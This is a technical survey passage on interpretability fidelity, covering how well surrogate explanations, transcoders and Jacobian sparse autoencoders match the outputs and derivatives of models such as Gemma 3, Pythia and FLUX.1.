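*Prediction fidelity* is the squared correlation between two models' log-odds over all prompts. *Attribution fidelity* is the squared correlation between the changes in the two models' log-odds, $\Delta\ell$, when one sentence or word is deleted at a time. These attributions are measured effects of ablation, not derivatives.

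*Mechanistic fidelity* compares what happens inside the models, so both must be open. If $z$ is the final normalised activation and $v$ is the difference between the unembedding vectors for "yes" and "no", then $\ell=z\cdot v$. A deletion that changes $z$ by $\Delta z$ has the effect

$$\Delta\ell = \Delta z\cdot v = \lVert\Delta z\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert\cos(\Delta z,v).$$

Chlenski and colleagues separately compare the size of the change, $\lVert\Delta z\rVert$, and its direction relative to the answer, $\cos(\Delta z,v)$. They also compare the models' attention to each part of the prompt. The table shows median squared correlations. The last row shows how well an open model's attention predicts another model's attributions.

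| Measure | Yes-or-no, sentences | Yes-or-no, words | WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 0.718 | 0.719 | 0.224 |
| Attribution | 0.451 | 0.168 | 0.152 |
| Size of internal change | 0.843 | 0.538 | 0.668 |
| Direction of internal change | 0.201 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Average attention | 0.904 | 0.801 | 0.852 |
| Attention predicting attribution | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

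Two models can thus agree well on answers, attend to the same words and react about equally strongly to a deletion, yet differ in which words support the answer. Their reactions differ mainly in direction. Most of the cosines are close to zero, so a modest rotation of $\Delta z$ is enough to reverse the sign of an attribution.

Measurement noise explains only part of this for whole sentences, since repeated measurements gave a squared correlation of at least 0.913. Similar models also did better, with two 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama reaching 0.956 for prediction and 0.826 for attribution.

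The gap between prediction and attribution is partly an artefact of pooling questions with different answers. Suppose two models each have log-odds of 2 when the right answer is yes and −2 when it is no, plus independent noise with a variance of 1. The answer contributes 4 of the total variance of 5, so the correlation between the models' log-odds is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. But among questions with the same answer, their log-odds are unrelated. Measuring the change in log-odds when a sentence is deleted removes this effect, because the part that depends only on the answer cancels in the subtraction.

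Real models behaved somewhat like this. Among questions with the answer yes, median fidelity was 0.498 for prediction and 0.428 for attribution. Among the subset that both models got right, the medians were 0.214 and 0.559. Keeping only correct answers narrows the range of log-odds, which puts prediction at a slight disadvantage in the second comparison. Still, high prediction fidelity seems neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for high attribution fidelity.

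The simplest measurement on an open model, its attributions, was also the most useful for studying a closed model. These attributions had a median squared correlation of 0.404 with the closed model's, compared with 0.267 for the direction of the open model's internal changes, 0.112 for their size, and almost zero for its attention.

Results vary widely between prompts, which these medians don't show. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to guess which sentence of a passage influenced GPT-4o most. On the third of prompts with the strongest support from a single segment, Qwen was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for choosing by word overlap. On the rest, it was right 47% of the time. Selecting prompts where Qwen was confident didn't improve its accuracy.

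The study covers short classification tasks and models that are no longer the newest. Deleting a sentence may also produce unnatural text that affects each model differently. This would lower attribution fidelity even if the models used intact passages similarly.

### Judging a concept explanation by the outputs it implies

Methods that discover concepts in an image classifier give, for each class, a few concept vectors and an importance for each. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, published at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2026, treat such an explanation as a surrogate for the last layer. Their measure, SURF, checks how well it predicts the logits. If $c_{ik}(h)$ is the amount of concept $k$ for class $i$ in the activation $h$, and $\alpha_{ik}$ is its importance, the surrogate's logit is

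$$\hat y_i=\sum_k \alpha_{ik}\,c_{ik}(h).$$

Kumar and Ahuja want three things from such a test. The surrogate should be as simple as possible, because it represents the reasoning a person would need to get from the explanation to the output. It should use the whole explanation, including the importances. The test should measure errors for all classes, not just the predicted one. SURF reports the mean absolute error of the logits and an error for probabilities, $\tfrac12\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|$, which is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

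SURF was tested on explanations of known quality. The perfect explanation consists of the last layer's own weights. Randomizing its importances worsens the SURF score, and randomizing its vectors too worsens it further. An earlier test, from the concept method ICE, reconstructs the activation from the concepts and runs the original last layer on it. It gave random importances a perfect score because it never uses the importances. Another, from the method ConceptSHAP, trains a small network to do the reconstruction. It found the right top class for 9% of images with the perfect explanation and 97.6% with the fully random one, presumably because the trained network compensated for the random explanation.

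The table shows results for a ResNet-50 that recognises 101 kinds of object. The discovery methods had five concepts per class.

| Explanation | Logit error | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| The layer's own weights | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Random importances | 2.70 | 0.862 | 97.5% |
| Random vectors and importances | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
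| MCD (several directions per concept) | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD (MCD with image segmentation) | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |

Most of these methods look excellent in the last column, but their errors over all classes are large. CRAFT does about as badly as random numbers. Kumar and Ahuja suggest that the errors are large mainly because most methods find the concepts for a class using only pictures of that class. The surrogate then has to predict, for example, the piano logit for a picture of a crab using concepts found only from pictures of pianos.

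For CRAFT, the reason may be simpler. Its importances are Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and are not meant as weights for a sum. In the earlier example, stripes had a coefficient of 50 and added 2 to the logit, and a second concept had a coefficient of 2 and added 0.4. Their Sobol indices are about 0.96 and 0.04. These rank the concepts correctly, but using them as weights without rescaling gives a logit of about 48 instead of 2.4. With the derivatives $w\cdot v_k$ as importances, the surrogate would be exact apart from whatever the concepts fail to reconstruct. So a poor SURF score shows that a person can't calculate the output from the explanation as given, not that the method found the wrong concepts or ranked them badly.

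### How the data weight an error in the Jacobian

SURF compares outputs, but at a linear layer one can work out exactly what such a comparison implies about derivatives. Let the layer compute $y=Wh$ and the surrogate $\hat y=\widehat W h$, leaving out constants. This covers SURF whenever the amount of a concept is a linear function of $h$. The two Jacobians are $W$ and $\widehat W$. With $D=W-\widehat W$, the mean squared output error is

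$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Dh\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\big[h^{\top}D^{\top}Dh\big]=\mathrm{tr}\big(D\,M\,D^{\top}\big),\qquad M=\mathbb{E}[hh^{\top}].$$

$M$ contains the *second moments* of the data, the average products of every pair of features. It has perpendicular eigenvectors $q_j$ of length 1 with eigenvalues $\lambda_j$, where $\lambda_j$ is the average squared size of the data along $q_j$. In these terms,

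$$\mathbb{E}\lVert Dh\rVert^2=\sum_j\lambda_j\lVert Dq_j\rVert^2 .$$

The output error is therefore the squared difference between the Jacobians, with each direction weighted by how far the data extend along it. If every $\lambda_j$ were 1, the output error would equal the Jacobian matching loss. SURF uses absolute errors, for which there is no such identity, but if $d$ is the row of $D$ for one class, the mean absolute error for that class is at most $\sqrt{d^{\top}Md}$.

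The formula explains the students that went by the background. Let one feature be 1 for a water bird and −1 for a land bird, and let a second feature describe the background in the same way. If the teacher uses only the bird and the student only the background, their gradients are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so $D=(1,-1)$. In the training pictures the two features are always equal, and

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad DMD^{\top}=1-1-1+1=0 .$$

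The outputs agree perfectly, even though the gradients are perpendicular. Swapping the backgrounds changes the off-diagonal entries of $M$ to −1 and raises the error to 4. Matching the Grad-CAM maps helped because it penalised a difference that matching the outputs did not penalise.

The weighting is useful for judging how a network behaves on data like the test data. If a hidden unit is always 0, an explanation loses nothing by ignoring its outgoing weights, but an unweighted comparison of Jacobians would penalise the explanation for doing so. The weighting also makes the result independent of the units in which features are measured. Recording a feature in units a tenth as large multiplies its values by ten and divides the derivatives with respect to it by ten, so the output error stays the same.

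It is a defect when someone uses the explanation to predict the effect of an intervention or of a change in the data. It can also hide large errors on rare inputs. Suppose the two derivatives with respect to some feature differ by 10, and the feature's second moment is 0.0001. The mean squared error is then 0.01. If the feature is always 0.01 or −0.01, no output is off by more than 0.1, which hardly matters. But if the feature is 1 for one input in 10,000 and 0 otherwise, the surrogate is off by 10 on that input, which is serious if the input is a tumour. The mean absolute error is even less sensitive to such rare errors, at 0.1 in the first case and 0.001 in the second.

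The same matrix affects training. Chormai and colleagues show that when one fits a linear map from a student's activations, the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of $M$ determine the curvature of the loss, so gradient descent corrects errors slowly in directions where $\lambda_j$ is small. Activations with a large mean make this worse. A feature with a variance of 1 has a second moment of 1 if its mean is 0, but 101 if its mean is 10. SubDistill therefore subtracts the means. When it did not subtract the student's means, its accuracy on the hardest of three CIFAR-100 tasks fell from 60.9% to 47.7%.

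An evaluator can change the weights by changing the test inputs, as the swapped backgrounds did. Another way is to add independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to every feature, which adds $\sigma^2$ to every eigenvalue:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert D(h+\xi)\rVert^2=\mathrm{tr}\big(DMD^{\top}\big)+\sigma^2\lVert D\rVert^2 .$$

This is exact for a linear layer, whereas Srinivas and Fleuret used an approximation for whole networks. Every direction then has a nonzero weight, but the evaluator has to decide how much weight to give directions that never occur in the data.

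## Comparing the Jacobians of language-model layers and their sparse replacements

SURF tests a surrogate for a classifier's final linear layer, where an exact formula relates output error to the Jacobians. Researchers who trace how a language model reaches an answer also need surrogates for nonlinear layers in the middle of the model, where no such formula holds.

These are the *MLP layers* of a transformer, which alternate with the attention layers and process each token position separately. An MLP layer reads the residual stream, computes the activations of thousands of neurons, and adds a weighted sum of the neurons' output vectors back to the stream. It is hard to follow a sparse-autoencoder feature through such a layer, because the feature affects many neurons and each neuron has its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature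 Circuits*, avoid the problem by replacing the layer with a *transcoder*, a much wider layer that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input with only a few active units, or features, at a time:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}x+b_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad T(x)=W_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b_{\mathrm{dec}} .$$

Feature $i$ has an *encoder* $e_i$, the row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ that determines what it responds to, and a *decoder* $d_i$, the column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ that it adds to the output.

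### How derivatives enter an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) uses transcoders to draw *attribution graphs*. The nodes are the input tokens, the active transcoder features and the output logits for one prompt, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. To compute the edges, researchers hold the attention weights and the divisors in the normalisation layers at their values for that prompt, much as RelP does. They also add an *error node* for the difference between each transcoder's output and that of the MLP it replaces, so the replacement model gives exactly the original output for that prompt. The replacement model is also linear as long as the same features stay active, so the contributions to a feature add up exactly to its value before the ReLU, apart from a constant.

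Suppose an earlier feature with activation $a$ writes the direction $v$ to the residual stream, and a later feature reads the direction $w$. Between them is one transcoder. Leaving out the normalisation factors, the effect that passes through the transcoder's feature $i$ is $a\,(e_i\cdot v)(w\cdot d_i)$. Summing over all its active features gives

$$a\sum_{i\ \text{active}}(w\cdot d_i)(e_i\cdot v)=a\,w^{\top}J_T(x)\,v,\qquad J_T(x)=\sum_{i\ \text{active}}d_i e_i^{\top}.$$

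$J_T$ is the transcoder's Jacobian, because an active ReLU has slope 1 and an inactive one has slope 0. To first order, the corresponding effect in the original model is $a\,w^{\top}J_M(x)\,v$, where $J_M$ is the MLP's Jacobian. If the two Jacobians disagree along these directions, the graph gives the wrong effect even if the transcoder's output matches the MLP's exactly.

For example, suppose the MLP computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$, the transcoder computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and $x_1=x_2$ in all the data. Then the outputs agree and the error node is zero, but the graph traces the output back to whichever feature wrote $x_2$, even though the MLP doesn't use $x_2$. When the outputs differ, the error node is a constant added for each prompt, so it corrects the output's value but not its slope.

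Olah (2025) describes the general worry in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* that a sparse replacement may produce the right outputs by a different mechanism from the original. He compares this to sorting, where very different algorithms return the same list.

### A ceiling set by the number of active features

Each product $d_i e_i^{\top}$ has rank 1, so a transcoder with $k$ active features has a Jacobian of rank at most $k$. The MLP's Jacobian usually has a much higher rank, so the two cannot match exactly.

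The closest possible match depends on the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ of $J_M$, which measure how strongly it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. Let $B$ be any matrix of rank $k$, and let $P$ be the projection onto the space that its columns span. The part of $J_M$ outside that space is perpendicular to $B$, so the cosine between $B$ and $J_M$ is at most $\lVert PJ_M\rVert/\lVert J_M\rVert$. A projection onto $k$ dimensions keeps at most $\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2$ of the squared size, and therefore

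$$\cos(B,J_M)\le\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2+\dots+\sigma_k^2}{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}} .$$

Keeping the $k$ largest terms of the singular value decomposition reaches this limit. If the singular values are 3, 2 and 1, their squares sum to 14, so the limit is $\sqrt{9/14}\approx 0.80$ for one active feature and $\sqrt{13/14}\approx 0.96$ for two.

Each token has its own limit on how closely the transcoder's Jacobian can match the layer's, and reaching that limit would require encoders and decoders that fit that token's Jacobian exactly. A transcoder has to build its Jacobians for all tokens from one fixed set of features, so it will normally fall short of the limit.

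Some other replacements avoid this limit on the Jacobian's rank. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) adds a *skip connection*, a linear map from the layer's input to its output, which adds a fixed matrix of any rank to the Jacobian. The skip connection lowered the output error without making the features less interpretable, but whatever passes through it bypasses the features. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (Oldfield and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each sparsely active unit its own full-rank linear map. This design had a lower error than transcoders with or without a skip connection at the same sparsity.

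### Measuring the alignment in Gemma 3

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured how well transcoder Jacobians match those of real MLP layers. Their measure, *Jacobian alignment*, is the cosine between the two flattened matrices. They took it from *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* by Lindsey, Chen and colleagues (2025).

They wanted to know whether transcoder features are better units of analysis than the MLP's own neurons. Many recent models use *gated* neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the input, $g=w_g\cdot x$ and $u=w_u\cdot x$, after passing the first through an activation function $\sigma$. The neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, and its gradient is

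$$\sigma'(g)\,u\,w_g+\sigma(g)\,w_u .$$

When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)\approx g$ and the gradient is about $u\,w_g+g\,w_u$. If $g$ and $u$ are also similar in size, the gradient points roughly along $w_u+w_g$ for positive $u$ and $w_u-w_g$ for negative $u$. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treat each neuron as two features, each with its own encoder direction. They call a transcoder feature a *neuron feature* if its encoder and decoder both closely match those of the same neuron, which in this experiment means cosine similarities above 0.7.

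The study tested six transcoders that Google DeepMind had trained on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, a sparser and a denser one for each model. The sample was 64 web texts of 128 tokens each, excluding the first three positions of each text, which left at most 8,000 positions. At each position, the study compared the MLP's Jacobian with the transcoder's full Jacobian, with the part of it that comes from neuron features, and with the part that comes from all the other features. The baseline was the MLP itself with only its $k$ most active neurons, where $k$ is the number of active transcoder features at that position. Each neuron contributes a matrix of rank 1, so the baseline's Jacobian has rank at most $k$ and the same ceiling applies to it.

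In Gemma 3 4B, the full transcoder had an alignment of about 0.3. Its neuron features alone did just as well, while its other features alone reached only about 0.05. In late layers, all six transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 below the baseline of sparsified neurons, which came most of the way to the ceiling. The transcoders' neuron features accounted for nearly all of their alignment, and their other features scored around 0.1.

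An alignment of 0.3 is low, because even after the best possible rescaling, a matrix with that cosine leaves 91% of the squared size of the MLP's Jacobian unexplained. Even 0.05 is above chance, though, since a random matrix of this size would typically have an alignment of about 0.0004.

The cosine of a sum also depends on the sizes of its parts. If the two groups of features contribute perpendicular matrices with cosines of 0.3 and 0.05, adding the second matrix leaves the total at 0.3 only if the second is about a third as large as the first. If they were equally large, the total would fall to about 0.25. So the other features seem to contribute a matrix that is both fairly small and poorly aligned.

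The baseline has a built-in advantage because the derivatives of the neurons it keeps are exactly the MLP's own. A gated neuron's gradient can change direction with the input, unlike a transcoder's fixed encoders. The comparison still shows that $k$ terms are enough for a clearly better match.

The treatment of normalisation may also widen the gap. Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output, and these transcoders are trained to predict the normalised version. Shabalin and Piotrowski correct for the fixed weights in that step, but they compare the transcoders with the Jacobian before normalisation. Normalising also divides the output by its own size, and differentiating this division removes the part of the Jacobian that points along the output. This mismatch can lower the transcoders' scores but not those of the sparsified neurons. If the removed part made up a tenth of the Jacobian's squared size,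 even a perfect transcoder would score only 0.95.

The cosine also gives full weight to directions in which real activations hardly vary, and training on outputs barely constrains the transcoder in those directions. An attribution graph uses the Jacobian only along directions that earlier features write and later features read, so alignment there could be higher or lower than 0.3.

### Outputs and derivatives favour different replacements

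Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared transcoders and sparsified neurons by their outputs, and which did better depended on the measure. Unexplained variance is the error in the layer's output relative to that output's variance. KL divergence measures how much the whole model's predicted probabilities change when the replacement is used. The replacement score is the share of influence in an attribution graph that passes through features instead of error nodes.

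| Measure | What it tests | Better replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained variance | The layer's output | Transcoders |
| KL divergence | The model's predictions | Neurons, with a learned correction |
| Replacement score | Completeness of the graph | Google DeepMind's transcoders |
| Jacobian alignment | The layer's derivatives | Neurons, without a correction |

The correction in the second row is a linear map that Shabalin and Piotrowski trained and applied to the sparsified layer's output. Without it, the neurons did badly on both output measures in Gemma 3 4B, and their squared error exceeded the output's variance. With it, their KL divergence fell below the transcoders' in this model and others. Adding terms to the correction lowered the unexplained variance but not the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's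 behaviour.

That may be right, but the comparison of KL divergences isn't fair. The linear map was trained with a direct penalty on KL divergence, while the transcoders were trained only to reproduce the layer's output. A transcoder with the same extra training might have done as well. The Jacobian result doesn't have this problem, since neither replacement was trained on derivatives.

A transcoder's initialization also affects its derivatives. When Shabalin and Piotrowski initialized the encoders to neuron directions instead of random ones, training reached the same loss sooner, and the finished transcoder had a higher average Jacobian alignment. So transcoders with similar output errors can differ in how well they match the MLP's derivatives. Adding Jacobian matching to training would address this more directly, perhaps with random projections to limit computation, though the rank ceiling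 would still apply.

### What the other features do

Shabalin and Piotrowski give two more reasons to distrust features that don't match a neuron. On one layer, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights, and looked for features that appeared in both. With *TopK* transcoders, which keep a fixed number of the most active features, 78% of the recurring features were neuron features in a transcoder with 32,000 features, and 48% in one with a million. The other features also stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, with a median cosine of 0.48.

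Both findings are much weaker for *JumpReLU* transcoders, whose features switch on above a learned threshold. Of 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred across runs but only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features were not neuron features. Most of the active features had also moved far from where they started. All six transcoders in the Jacobian test were JumpReLU transcoders, so neither type clearly shows all three weaknesses. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't explain the recurring features that don't match neurons.

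A feature can also detect a real concept without describing how the layer works. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", the transcoder feature that best detected the pair was chosen from the early layers of Gemma 3 4B. For 75.6% of the pairs, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the pair. The figure for individual neurons was 0%. Someone who wants to find texts about social security would therefore prefer the transcoder, regardless of how well its Jacobian matches the layer's.

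Their arithmetic experiment suggests that poorly aligned features can matter too. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the residual stream, of which 63 closely match those neurons and 24 don't. Subtracting the contributions of all 87 lowered accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. Subtracting only the 63 lowered it to 75.2%, and subtracting only the 24 had no noticeable effect.

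They regard the 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But if all these tests used the same strength, removing the 24 after the 63 caused a further drop of 45 points. The 24 therefore look more like the backup components that complicate activation patching.

The evidence is preliminary for *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features write to several later layers. In two of these transcoders, features that wrote more to later layers matched neurons less well, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93. This fits the argument in *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026), but Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't measure whether the poorly matched features misrepresent the computation.

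### Making the Jacobian sparse instead of matching it

Another way to avoid wrong derivatives is to keep the original MLP and change only the features that describe its input and output. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train one sparse autoencoder on the MLP's input $x$ and another on its output $y$. If $D$ contains the decoders of the active input features and $E$ the encoders of the active output features, the chain rule gives the Jacobian from one set of features to the other:

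$$J=E\,J_M\,D .$$

This matrix contains the MLP's own derivatives in new coordinates, so there is no second Jacobian to match. However, it may be *dense*, with every output feature depending on every input feature, and then it explains little. Farnik and colleagues therefore penalise the absolute values of its entries during training. With reconstructions $\hat x$ and $\hat y$, and $k$ active features on each side, the loss is

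$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat x)+\mathrm{MSE}(y,\hat y)+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}| ,$$

where MSE is the mean squared error and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

A small example shows how new coordinates can help. Let

$$J_M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output depends on both inputs. If the input features are instead the directions $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, the Jacobian becomes

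$$J_M\,\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}\sqrt2&0\\0&\sqrt2\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each output now depends on a single feature. The sum of absolute values has fallen from 4 to about 2.83, although the function is the same.

With 32,000 features on each side, the full Jacobian has about a billion entries for every token. But the method needs derivatives only between the $k$ active features on each side. With $k=32$, that is 1,024 entries, about a million times fewer. Farnik and colleagues also derived a formula for the simple MLPs in their experiments that computes these entries with three matrix multiplications instead of $k$ backward passes. Training a pair of Jacobian autoencoders took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for one ordinary autoencoder, so the penalty added about 9% to the time needed to train two ordinary ones.

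In Pythia-410M, the penalty greatly reduced the number of large entries. With a moderate penalty, the autoencoders preserved the model's performance almost as well as ordinary ones, and their features scored about the same on an automatic test of interpretability. Stronger penalties made the reconstructions worse, almost entirely on the output side.

As a control, Farnik and colleagues applied the method to networks with random weights. The trained networks had substantially sparser Jacobians, and the penalty increased their sparsity by a larger factor. This is good evidence that the sparsity partly reflects what the model learned, because an optimiser that could make any layer look simple would have done equally well on random weights.

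Farnik and colleagues also checked whether the derivatives predict larger changes. When they lowered an input feature's activation by 1, from a typical value of about 2.5, the Jacobian closely predicted the size of the change in the output feature for 97.7% of pairs of input and output features. Many of these predictions were probably easy, because training pushes most derivatives towards zero and the Jacobian correctly predicts no change for an unconnected pair. Most failures happened when the change carried an output feature across the threshold at which it switches off, as in the saturating function from earlier. They accept that a sparse Jacobian doesn't by itself imply a sparse computation.

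Compared with transcoders, Jacobian autoencoders give correct but less convenient derivatives. In a transcoder, the product $d_i e_i^{\top}$ is the same for every input, and only the set of active features changes. The entries of $E J_M D$ also change with the slopes of the MLP's neurons, so a connection on one prompt may be weaker or missing on another. Lange and colleagues cite such input-dependent Jacobians as a reason to use transcoders for tracing circuits. Jacobian autoencoders also cover only one layer at a time, and Farnik and colleagues haven't yet extended them to the gated MLPs that most recent models use.

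### Transcoders in an image generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, applied transcoders and attribution graphs to FLUX.1, a transformer that generates an image by removing noise in several steps. FLUX.1 processes the text prompt and the image in separate streams that interact through attention. Mazur et al. trained a transcoder for each stream in each layer they studied, and gave each transcoder the current denoising step as an extra input.

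The evaluation compared the transcoders' output errors with those of sparse autoencoders that reconstruct the MLP's output from itself. At equal sparsity, the transcoders did as well or slightly better in all six comparisons. This is a respectable result, because predicting the output from the MLP's input is harder than reconstructing it. But the comparison doesn't test the transcoders' derivatives, which the attribution graphs depend on.

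Mazur and colleagues tested the graphs by intervention. Given a prompt for a white stop sign, the model often generates a red one. In the graph for a "red" feature in the image stream, features for red things on the words "stop sign" raise its value, and features for the requested colour lower it. They suppressed the red feature and three text features from its graph on eight prompts with unusual colours. The table shows how often the images had the right colour and how often the intervention destroyed the object.

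| Features suppressed | Right colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| The red feature | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| The red feature and three that are often active with it | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| The red feature and three from its graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The graph clearly helped to find useful features. But choosing features by how often they were active with the red feature, which involves no derivatives, gave the right colour almost as often as using the graph. The difference of 5.4 points isn't statistically significant. The interventions also multiplied each activation by −80, so they show what happens far outside the normal range and can't confirm the sizes of the edges in the graph.

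A Jacobian test would check those edges more directly. For a source direction $v$ and a target direction $w$ on either side of an MLP, one could compare $w^{\top}J_T v$ with $w^{\top}J_M v$ for the same image and denoising step. A single directional derivative through the MLP gives $J_M v$, which can be multiplied by any target's $w^{\top}$, so the test wouldn't require a full Jacobian. The test could also include ordinary edges, not just those that suggested an interesting experiment.

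The Jacobian comparison would be worth repeating for each stream and step, because the computation changes so much as the image forms. In graphs for 20 image features, the text stream's share of total attribution fell from 89.9% at the first of four steps to 5.4% at the last. A transcoder could have accurate derivatives at one step and poor ones at another, and an output error averaged over all steps wouldn't show the difference.
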